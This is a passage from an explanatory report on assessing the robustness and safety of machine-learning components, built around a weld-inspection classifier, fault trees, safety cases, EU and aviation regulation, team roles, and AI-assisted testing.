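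In one case study, an underwater robot in a simulated water tank had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel. Training the detector on attacked images lowered its mAP score on test images from 0.917 to 0.854, but Dong and colleagues found that it still improved estimated reliability. In another, a real ground robot had to recognise five traffic signs. The same kind of training lowered mAP from 0.988 to 0.801, and the score for one-way signs fell from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large loss of ordinary performance can make the detector less reliable overall.

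In a third case, a medical model with 11 inputs predicted how severe COVID-19 would be in cancer patients. The cell method agreed with a simpler estimate from 100,000 random samples. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but weaker evidence for the assumptions behind it, which could fail on a weld line in several ways:

| Assumption | How it could fail for the welds |
|---|---|
| Very similar images have the same right label | A hairline crack changes only a few pixels |
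| The collected data match the operational profile | The team collected extra defects for training |
| The model beats guessing in every cell | It has never seen one kind of crack |
| All inputs inside a cell are equally likely | Vibration changes edges much more than flat areas |
| The separate estimates are independent | One labelling mistake affects many cells |
| For images, the main uncertainty is which cells the team tested | The profile itself is only a rough guess |

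Dong and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and doubt that any equally rigorous method has weaker assumptions. For the weld line, using three conditions, each with a measured share and real test images, is probably more convincing than using thousands of cells. This simpler approach can miss differences within a condition, such as between light and heavy dirt, but everyone who has to approve the result can check it.

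### From a wrong label to an accident

Dong and colleagues use two established safety analysis methods to find out what a component's errors can cause. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team asks what would happen if each piece of data in the system were wrong, late or missing. For the underwater robot, a wrong label could lead to erratic navigation, an unsafe distance from a pipeline, or a collision.

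Engineers then draw a fault tree, which shows how failures combine. At an OR gate, any one failure is enough to cause the next event, so small probabilities roughly add up. At an AND gate, all the failures have to happen together. Engineers may multiply the probabilities only if the failures are independent.

Suppose the factory adds a second camera check, which misses 10% of defective welds when tested alone. The classifier misses 2.4 a day, so if the two checks' misses were independent, 0.24 a day would get past both, or about one every four days. But hairline cracks may be hard for both to detect. If the second check misses half of the defective welds that the classifier misses, 1.2 a day get through, five times as many. The factory should therefore test the second check on the defective welds that the classifier misses.

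Redundancy, or using more than one component for the same job, helps most when the components fail for different reasons. If two classifiers use the same camera, a dirty lens can make both fail. A second camera would solve that problem, but vibration from a shared mount could still affect both cameras. An ultrasonic test would not depend on a lens or on lighting.

A monitor checks whether the component is working in conditions it can handle. Suppose the factory installs a monitor that recognises 90% of dirty-lens images and sends them to inspectors, who get 2% wrong. The error rate for dirty-lens images falls from 20% to 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%, and the overall rate falls from 1.7% to about 1.4%. With the loose mount and the dirtier lens, the overall rate would be about 1.9% with the monitor instead of 2.75% without it, although the classifier's robustness score is the same in all these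 cases.

The monitor also adds to the inspectors' workload. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other images, the inspectors receive about 280 images a day under the original profile and about 550 under the new one. If they have time for only 300, they may start to rush, and their error rate may rise above 2%. Engineers therefore need to test a fallback at the workload it would have to handle in bad conditions.

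The safe fallback depends on the system. A factory can stop the line. The underwater robot can navigate by sound or keep a greater distance when its visual recognition is uncertain. An aircraft that is about to land has fewer options, so a monitor that only switches off the landing assistant may act too late to help.

### Why three photographs are not three independent chances

Suppose the camera photographs each weld three times, and a cracked weld passes only if the classifier misses the crack in all three photographs. If the errors were independent, the chance of that would be 1.7% × 1.7% × 1.7%, or about 5 in a million.

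However, the lens doesn't become clean between photographs. If all three share the same condition, the chance is

0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.08 × 0.05³ + 0.02 × 0.2³ ≈ 171 in a million

This is about 35 times higher, and over 90% of it comes from the dirty lens. The true figure may be even higher, because the calculation assumes that errors are independent within each condition. If a crack is too faint for the classifier to detect, the classifier will miss it every time. In the extreme case, the extra photographs don't help, and the chance of a miss stays at 1.7%, or 17,000 in a million.

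The same problem affects video. A car's camera may record 30 images of a pedestrian in one second, but consecutive images are so similar that a detector that misses the pedestrian in one is likely to miss them in the next. The error rate per image is therefore a poor measure of how often the car misses a pedestrian for long enough to hit one.

Dong and colleagues count only the image in which an object first appears, because their model requires independent inputs. This removes repeated images of one object, but different objects can still share the same fog or dirty lens. They treat the detector's ability to locate the object, react in time and keep tracking it as separate claims, which they leave for later work. A safety engineer would do better to test whole video sequences and count how many contain a dangerously long run of errors.

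### What the safety case has to contain

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Dong and colleagues, some industries, such as nuclear energy in the UK, have to produce one by law.

The claim that a system is "acceptably safe" is too vague to test. Dong and colleagues replace it with the claim that the system meets a list of safety requirements, and add a separate claim that meeting them is enough to make the system acceptably safe. They then divide the requirements among the components. They also state every assumption as a claim, so somebody has to justify it, and a reviewer who rejects it can see which conclusions depend on it.

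For the weld classifier, the entry could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier misses fewer than 2.5% of defective welds in normal production, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | Tests on 1,000 defective welds in each of the three conditions, and records of how often each condition occurs |
| Assumptions | Future welds resemble the tested ones, and the recorded shares stay about the same |
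| Limits | The claim excludes blur above 2 pixels, new weld types and deliberate tampering |
| Triggers for reassessment | Dirty-lens images exceed 3.5% in any week, the later checks find more missed defects than expected, or the factory changes the model, camera, lamp or steel supplier |

The test results, the claim and the trigger must be consistent. With 1,000 defective welds per condition and the error rates from the example, the upper bound on the overall miss rate is about 2.2%, which supports the claim of 2.5%. If dirty-lens images replace clean ones until they make up 3.5% of the total, the upper bound rises to almost 2.5%, which is why the trigger is set at that share. At 2.75%, the factory with the loose mount exceeds the claimed rate even though its model hasn't changed.

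The evidence would be hard to get. The line makes about three defective welds a day while the lens is dirty, so collecting 1,000 would take about a year. The factory would probably have to dirty a lens on purpose and then show that the dirt resembles what builds up in production.

The 2.5% limit also needs a justification. Dong and colleagues describe several principles that regulators use. British law requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the US has a similar rule for medical devices. For many ML systems, Dong and colleagues favour comparison with human performance, but they found too little data on human divers to set a target for the underwater robot. A factory that is about to replace its inspectors should therefore first record how many defects they miss.

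A safety case also has to stay current. Dong and colleagues suggest continuously estimating the operational profile from data collected in use, and adding software that detects sudden changes. This monitoring takes relatively little work, because nobody has to label the welds to count blurred images. The software would miss changes it wasn't designed to detect, such as a new kind of crack, so the factory also needs to inspect a random sample of the welds that the classifier passed.

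### What aviation authorities ask for

EASA wants learning assurance for a trained model. This is planned, systematic work to show that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model generalises well and is robust enough for its requirements. It covers every step from data to the implemented model, so a good robustness score is only one part of the evidence. EASA also adjusts its objectives to the level of risk, so a minor assistant needs less evidence than a system whose failure could cause a crash.

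EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* comes from a research project on data quality, generalisation and robustness in the approval of ML applications. It describes training data as samples of the operational context and concludes that critical systems need better ways to establish trust. If the samples don't match the conditions of real flights, even a careful robustness test can give the wrong error rate, as the weld example shows.

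EASA's latest concept paper adds coverage of more highly automated systems and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. According to AVweb, a second set of proposed rules will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. Until then, applicants have a clearer idea of what kinds of evidence EASA wants than of how much will be enough.

The planned industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to supply more detail, but it has missed its June 2026 target. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between August and mid-September 2025. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026.

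The group plans to publish supporting information and example uses by June 30, 2027. Even if the standard appears on time, engineers may have to apply it for six months without the worked examples that newcomers to ML would need most.

The standard's first issue will leave out the most critical aircraft functions, but US researchers are already studying them. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) uses an approach called Overarching Properties, which requires the developer to show three properties instead of following a fixed process. The specified behaviour must be the right one, the system must behave as specified in foreseeable conditions, and anything extra in the system must do no unacceptable harm. A robustness test mainly supports the second property and can't reveal that the specified behaviour is wrong.

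This research doesn't commit the FAA to approving such a system. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to use ML in aircraft and how to certify it with confidence.

### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the AI Act (European Commission) requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness and keep it throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Where appropriate, developers must also protect them against adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

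The article allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. This fits the weld example, where a monitor made the whole system safer without changing the classifier. A team that reports only the classifier's robustness score may therefore leave out some of its best evidence.

In July 2026, the European Union postponed these duties, partly because the supporting standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain biometric systems, and from August 2, 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one.

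The weld classifier may not count as high-risk. Under the amended Act, AI used only for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. A classifier that looks for scratches in paint would probably not be a safety component. One that looks for cracks in a car's frame is much more likely to be one, although the Act also considers what kind of product the AI belongs to. The company's lawyers can therefore also use the safety engineer's fault tree, which shows whether a wrong label can lead to an injury.

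Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to every regulated product. The amendment moved machinery to a group of products covered by their own laws, and the Commission has to add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2, 2028. Aviation is in the same group, so EASA's rules have to take the Act's requirements into account, but an aircraft maker will deal mainly with EASA.

Systems already on the market before the Act's duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, and manufacturers can continue to sell new units of the same model. A good safety case requires reassessment even when only the conditions of use change. Those conditions were all that had changed when the weld factory's error rate rose from 1.7% to 2.75%. That alone would not end an exemption, but the factory would still need to reassess the system's safety.

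### The numbers that nobody has set

Article 15 sets no thresholds, lists no perturbations and requires no particular number of test images. It directs the Commission only to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. EASA likewise expects applicants to justify their own values, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series describes methods without setting a universal pass mark.

European standards may eventually clarify what "appropriate" means. According to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a standard for quality management under the Act has been published, but those for risk management and trustworthiness are still under development. The part on robustness is at an especially early stage. Work on it as a separate document began on August 4, 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

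The tolerable loss depends on the use, so a universal threshold would probably be a bad standard, even though it would be easy to check. A more useful standard could specify the method instead, by requiring a measured operational profile, a separate result for each condition, an upper bound that allows for chance, and a limit derived from the harm that the whole system can tolerate.

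## How should a mixed team divide the work, and what support does it need?

No single engineer is likely to have all the knowledge that a robustness assessment requires. The safety engineer may know what a missed crack can do to a driver but not how the classifier resizes its images, and the ML engineer may know the reverse. A reasonable division for the weld factory would be:

| Task | Who leads | What the leader has to know | Who else contributes |
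|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and condition analysis | Systems and safety engineers | How the line works and what a wrong label can cause | ML engineer: what tends to confuse such models |
| Threshold | Safety engineer | How much harm the whole system can tolerate | Systems engineer: the conversion into pixels |
| Test data | Data engineer | Where each image came from and how often each condition occurs | Weld inspectors: the right labels |
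| Final test run | Test engineer | The tool's settings and the margin for chance | ML engineer: the connection to the model |
| Diagnosis | ML engineer | How data and training affect errors | Data and systems engineers: faults outside the model |
| Acceptance | Safety engineer | Whether the evidence supports the safety case | A manager who can stop the line |

### From hazards to test data

Engineers outside ML already have methods for the first task. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists how each part can fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. If a dirty lens scores 9 × 3 × 7 = 189 and vibration scores 9 × 6 × 2 = 108, the team should look at dirt first, even though vibration is more common.

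*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps, but its detection score is higher for failures that are easier to detect. Multiplying by that score would give those failures higher priority, so a team should use the usual scale, on which 10 means hardest to detect.

FMEA looks at failures one at a time, so it can miss accidents in which every part works as intended. For example, a monitor may correctly send unclear images to the inspectors, who then have too many to check carefully. System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is better at finding such problems. The team maps who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. It then asks when each command would be unsafe because it is missing, wrong or badly timed.

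Rismani and colleagues asked 30 practitioners at six companies about using both methods for the social and ethical risks of ML. They concluded that the methods provide useful structure but are hard to fit into fast-paced ML development. A car-parts factory may find them easier to fit in, because its engineers probably already use FMEA.

The next step is to turn the hazards into requirements. Mattioli and colleagues want every system requirement assigned to the ML component to lead to a requirement for the model, the data, or both. Vibration leads to requirements for both, since the model must tolerate 2 pixels of blur and the test data must include images blurred by that much.

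They also want requirements that arise during development to go back to the system safety assessment. Suppose the ML engineer halves the size of every image to save computing time. The safety engineer needs to know about even a technical change like this, because it could make a hairline crack disappear.

One difficulty with test data is that people in different roles worry about different mistakes. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at a car maker about leakage, an overlap between training and test data that makes test results look too good. They concluded that ML engineers mainly think about how to split the data, whereas design and verification engineers think about whether the data represent real driving.

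The weld data could include a second photograph of a weld from the training set, or they could lack images from a dirty lens. The data engineer has to check for both problems.

The difference between roles may be smaller than this suggests. Only two design engineers and two verification engineers took part, and Babu and colleagues also report that all the participants defined leakage in much the same way. But the verification engineers described leakage as the same data appearing in both sets, while a data scientist also counted very similar data. Under the narrower definition, a second photograph of the same weld would be allowed in the other set. The factory can avoid this problem with a rule that no weld may appear in both sets.

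### Who should run the test?

In Awadid and Robert's process, the ML engineer runs the perturbation test, for good reasons. The ML engineer knows what kind of images the model takes, so is less likely to give it pixel values in the wrong range. If the model fails, the ML engineer can examine the failures and start fixing them the same day. The process also covers only the first evaluation, before anyone converts the model for the factory's hardware, when quick feedback matters more than impartiality.

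An independent tester is useful because a test involves many small choices, such as which images to exclude and how to count "unknown" answers. Someone who has spent months on a model can easily make these choices in its favour without being dishonest. Retraining the model until one version passes also makes a lucky pass more likely.

An ML engineer can also build the same misunderstanding into both the model and the test. If they wrongly assume that blur arises after the software resizes the image, they will add it at that point in the test too. A test engineer who starts from the written requirement might notice that camera shake blurs the image before it is resized.

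But independent testers often know less about the system. Owotogbe and colleagues make this point about audits, in which someone judges whether the evidence supports a claim of robustness. External auditors are more independent of the developers, but internal auditors may know the system better. Owotogbe and colleagues want every audit report to state who chose and paid the auditor, whether the auditor helped build the system, and what the auditor could not inspect.

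The best arrangement for the weld factory is probably for both people to run tests. During development, the ML engineer tests as often as necessary on development images. After the conversion, the test engineer runs the final test once, using limits set in advance and images the ML engineer has never seen.

The ML engineer still writes the code that connects the model to the testing tool. To check this code, the test engineer can run it on 100 unaltered development images and compare each answer and its probability with the ML engineer's results. If the two sets of results differ by more than rounding would explain, the pixel range, the colours or the resizing may be wrong, and the team should postpone the test. The test engineer doesn't have to know which is the cause.

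Attack tests need a specialist, so the independent person should be a second ML engineer. A small company might have to hire one for a few days.

### Diagnosis and acceptance

If the final test fails, the ML engineer has to see some of the failures to find the cause. Those images can no longer be used as unseen test data, so the data engineer should hold back a second set from the start. Collecting it can be slow when defects are rare. Another 300 defective welds, the minimum needed to test the limit on missed defects, would take a little over two days' production even if the inspectors found every defect.

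The model is only one possible cause of a failure. The team can run the same images through the model before and after conversion. If only the converted version fails, the conversion is probably the cause. Inspectors can check whether the images that the model got wrong are labeled correctly, and the systems engineer can check whether the camera or the lamp has changed.

Some software highlights the parts of an image that influenced the model's answer. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that such explanations can be unstable or misleading, so they don't prove what caused the answer. If the software highlights a clamp beside the weld, for example, the ML engineer can cover the clamp in the image and see whether the answer changes.

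Sometimes a team disagrees about whether the model or the human evaluators are right. *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a data scientist whose model marked more defects than human evaluators did. Some colleagues concluded that the model was worse, although it may have found defects that people missed. A score based on the human labels can't settle such a disagreement, but the weld factory could cut open some of the disputed welds.

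For acceptance, Owotogbe and colleagues want organisations to name the people who investigate a problem, decide on a correction, and approve continued use if nobody can fully fix it. It is best to name them before the test, while nobody knows whose schedule a failure would delay. Whoever approves continued use also needs the authority to stop the line, which a test engineer may not have.

### Where mixed teams go wrong

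Studies of collaboration suggest that unclear responsibilities are a common problem. Azamnouri and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a global semiconductor company, including data scientists, software developers, a process engineer and a physicist. They identified 16 problems, and participants mentioned unclear roles most often. Seven mentioned poor communication early in a project, and six mentioned colleagues who knew too little about ML.

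The process engineer described a task expected to take about 100 hours that took about two after a direct conversation with another department. This is one person's account, but it shows why the systems engineer and the ML engineer should discuss the blur requirement before either starts work. Written documents don't always replace such a conversation, since two participants said colleagues ignored existing documentation.

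The interviews mostly reflect the views of ML practitioners. All 12 participants had worked with ML, seven were data scientists or ML engineers, and none had the job title of safety or test engineer. Safety engineers might have complained instead that ML engineers know too little about hazards.

*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021) reports a larger study, with 45 participants from 28 organisations. Smaller organisations and those new to ML struggled more with collaboration and had little advice available. A factory introducing its first classifier may therefore need the most support. Neither study measured how often these problems lead to a wrong test result.

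### Forms of support

Apart from its tools, Confiance.ai mainly supports teams with process models in Capella, a systems engineering tool. A model can show each activity, who performs it and what information it needs. If the blur test needs a maximum blur in pixels and nobody in the diagram supplies it, the team can see that the value is missing before the test begins.

Systems, data and ML engineers developed the models together and chose Capella because many of them already knew it. A table would probably work nearly as well for a factory that doesn't use Capella.

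A process model doesn't include a method for choosing the maximum blur, and there is little evidence about how much such models help. Azamnouri and colleagues describe a study in which Wu (2024) interviewed 11 professionals and suggested, without measuring improvements, that the traditional V-model could reduce scattered documentation and confusion about responsibilities in ML projects.

A shared vocabulary takes less work to provide. Suppose a requirement says that blur may increase missed defects by 1%, and the classifier misses 5% of defects in sharp images. One engineer may read this as allowing a miss rate of up to 6% in blurred images, and another as allowing up to 5.05%. The team can prevent this confusion with a page of definitions that uses examples from its own product.

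Guidance for choosing tests should start from the risk rather than the tool. Owotogbe and colleagues want the guidance to specify which tests to run, which evidence to examine and when the team needs further review. For the welds, it could recommend a perturbation test for vibration and new photographs after a change of steel supplier. It should also include an instruction for the test engineer to call a specialist if someone could tamper with the metal.

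Reports need two levels of detail because a plant manager and a second test engineer need different things from them. For the hypothetical blur test, the manager's summary could say:

> The classifier has not met the blur requirement, which allows accuracy to fall by at most 3 points. The measured fall was 2.6 points, but the true fall could be about 3.4. The classifier missed 22 of 200 defects in blurred images, compared with 10 in sharp ones.

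The technical version would add the result for each image, the settings, and the model and tool versions. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend linking the summary and the technical version to the same record of evidence. Otherwise, someone might update the technical results after a repeat test and leave the old conclusion in the summary.

Training should also differ by role. The test engineer may need to learn about pixel ranges and sampling error, and the ML engineer about hazard analysis. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest including simulated failures in the training. For example, an instructor could give the test engineer a finished test in which some test welds also appear in the training data, and see whether the engineer notices. Unlike a satisfaction survey, this would show whether the training works.

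### A defined job in the US military

The US Department of Defense (DoD) has made this kind of work a separate job. DoD's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* lists more than 60 core tasks, skills and areas of knowledge for the role. Specialists turn operational requirements into test requirements, test AI under attack in realistic conditions, build assurance cases (which include safety cases), and explain the results to leaders.

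None of these specialists' tasks involves designing or training models, so they could count as non-ML engineers. Still, they have to understand ML theory, programming languages used for AI, and tools for testing robustness. This suggests that good support can reduce the amount of ML a tester has to learn but can't eliminate it.

Few people will have every skill on the list, so a factory might do better to use it as a checklist for the whole team. Someone on the weld team must know safety standards, such as ISO 26262 for cars, although the list includes this knowledge only among the additional items. The factory would also have to add a requirement that the specialist be independent of the developers.

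### What 128 practitioners want from a robustness audit

Owotogbe and colleagues' 2026 study of audits provides the most direct evidence about what support people want. They searched 2,890 records, kept 74 research papers, and derived 43 requirements for robustness audits from them. They asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were a 4 or a 5.

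Agreement was 86.2% for the three requirements on fitting robustness checks into existing workflows, 82.8% for the two on knowledge and skills, and 81.3% for the one on making tools and documents accessible to their users. The ratings for individual requirements show more about the forms of support described above:

| Requirement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Document risks, evidence and conclusions | 86.7% |
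| Provide training for each role | 84.4% |
| Involve experts early | 81.3% |
| Use shared terminology | 76.6% |
| Provide dashboards and graphs | 76.6% |
| Give practical guidance | 75.8% |
| Include an independent review | 75.8% |

The order shouldn't guide a factory's budget, because the top and bottom rows differ by only 14 people. Respondents could also easily agree that an audit should include something desirable, since they didn't have to choose between, say, training and an independent review. Only 3.9% disagreed with independent review, but 20.3% were neutral.

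The participants may not be typical of the people who judge safety-critical products. Owotogbe and colleagues invited 1,720 people they found through GitHub and LinkedIn, and kept 128 of the 143 who responded. Of these 128, 57% were aged 18 to 24. About 40% had less than a year of experience in assessing or auditing robustness, and another 41% had one to three years. The researchers did not compare job roles statistically, so the results don't show whether test engineers want different support from ML engineers.

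Most importantly, nobody has tried the requirements in a real audit. Survey participants found them sensible, but this doesn't show that they lead to better decisions. Workflow integration had the highest agreement of any category, but one participant still called it "important but not foundational".

### Can AI assistants fill the gap?

An AI assistant could write the code that connects a model to a testing tool, choose the conditions to test, or explain the results. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) describes AI agents that do similar work for ordinary software, writing or running tests after a tester gives them a task and some context. Researchers usually judge these agents on benchmarks, for example by the share of generated tests that run or pass. That share is a poor measure for robustness tests, because a program can run without errors and still apply the wrong amount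 of blur.

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) comes closer to what a test engineer needs. Its agent looks for conditions in which a vision model fails, without access to the model's internals. A person first lists the kinds of condition and the options for each. The agent chooses a combination, other software turns it into an image, and the agent observes whether the vision model fails. A statistical model uses the results to estimate where other failures are likely, and sometimes overrides the agent's next choice.

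Martin and colleagues first tried this on a classifier of coloured digits, after removing some digits or colours from its training data. The agent found failures faster when they followed a pattern, such as failures on every 7, than when they were scattered at random.

A later experiment tested a real system that detects other aircraft, with 1,440 combinations of time of day, cloud, background, season and weather. The agent found failures faster than random testing. It did much worse when it could decide when to consult the statistical model, partly because it could repeat earlier tests. Fixed rules about what to test next may therefore be useful even with a capable assistant.

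The method still needs an expert to define the conditions. In the aircraft test, 216 of the 1,440 combinations have heavy rain, snow or a thunderstorm under a clear sky, and someone who knows the operating conditions would probably remove most of them. Another AI model, GPT-4o, generated the images, so some failures may come from unrealistic images instead of difficult weather. Martin and colleagues did not test whether the agent helps people who aren't ML specialists.

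No published study seems to measure whether an AI assistant helps test or safety engineers get a correct robustness result. Current assistants are much more capable than GPT-4o and can probably write the connecting code and calculate the margin for chance. They are more likely to make mistakes when the work depends on facts nobody has given them, such as which photographs show the same weld.

An assistant can also weaken independence. If the ML engineer and the test engineer use the same one, it may make the same mistake in the model's image processing and in the test. The test engineer should keep some checks that don't depend on the assistant, such as blurring a half-black, half-white image and measuring the width of the edge.
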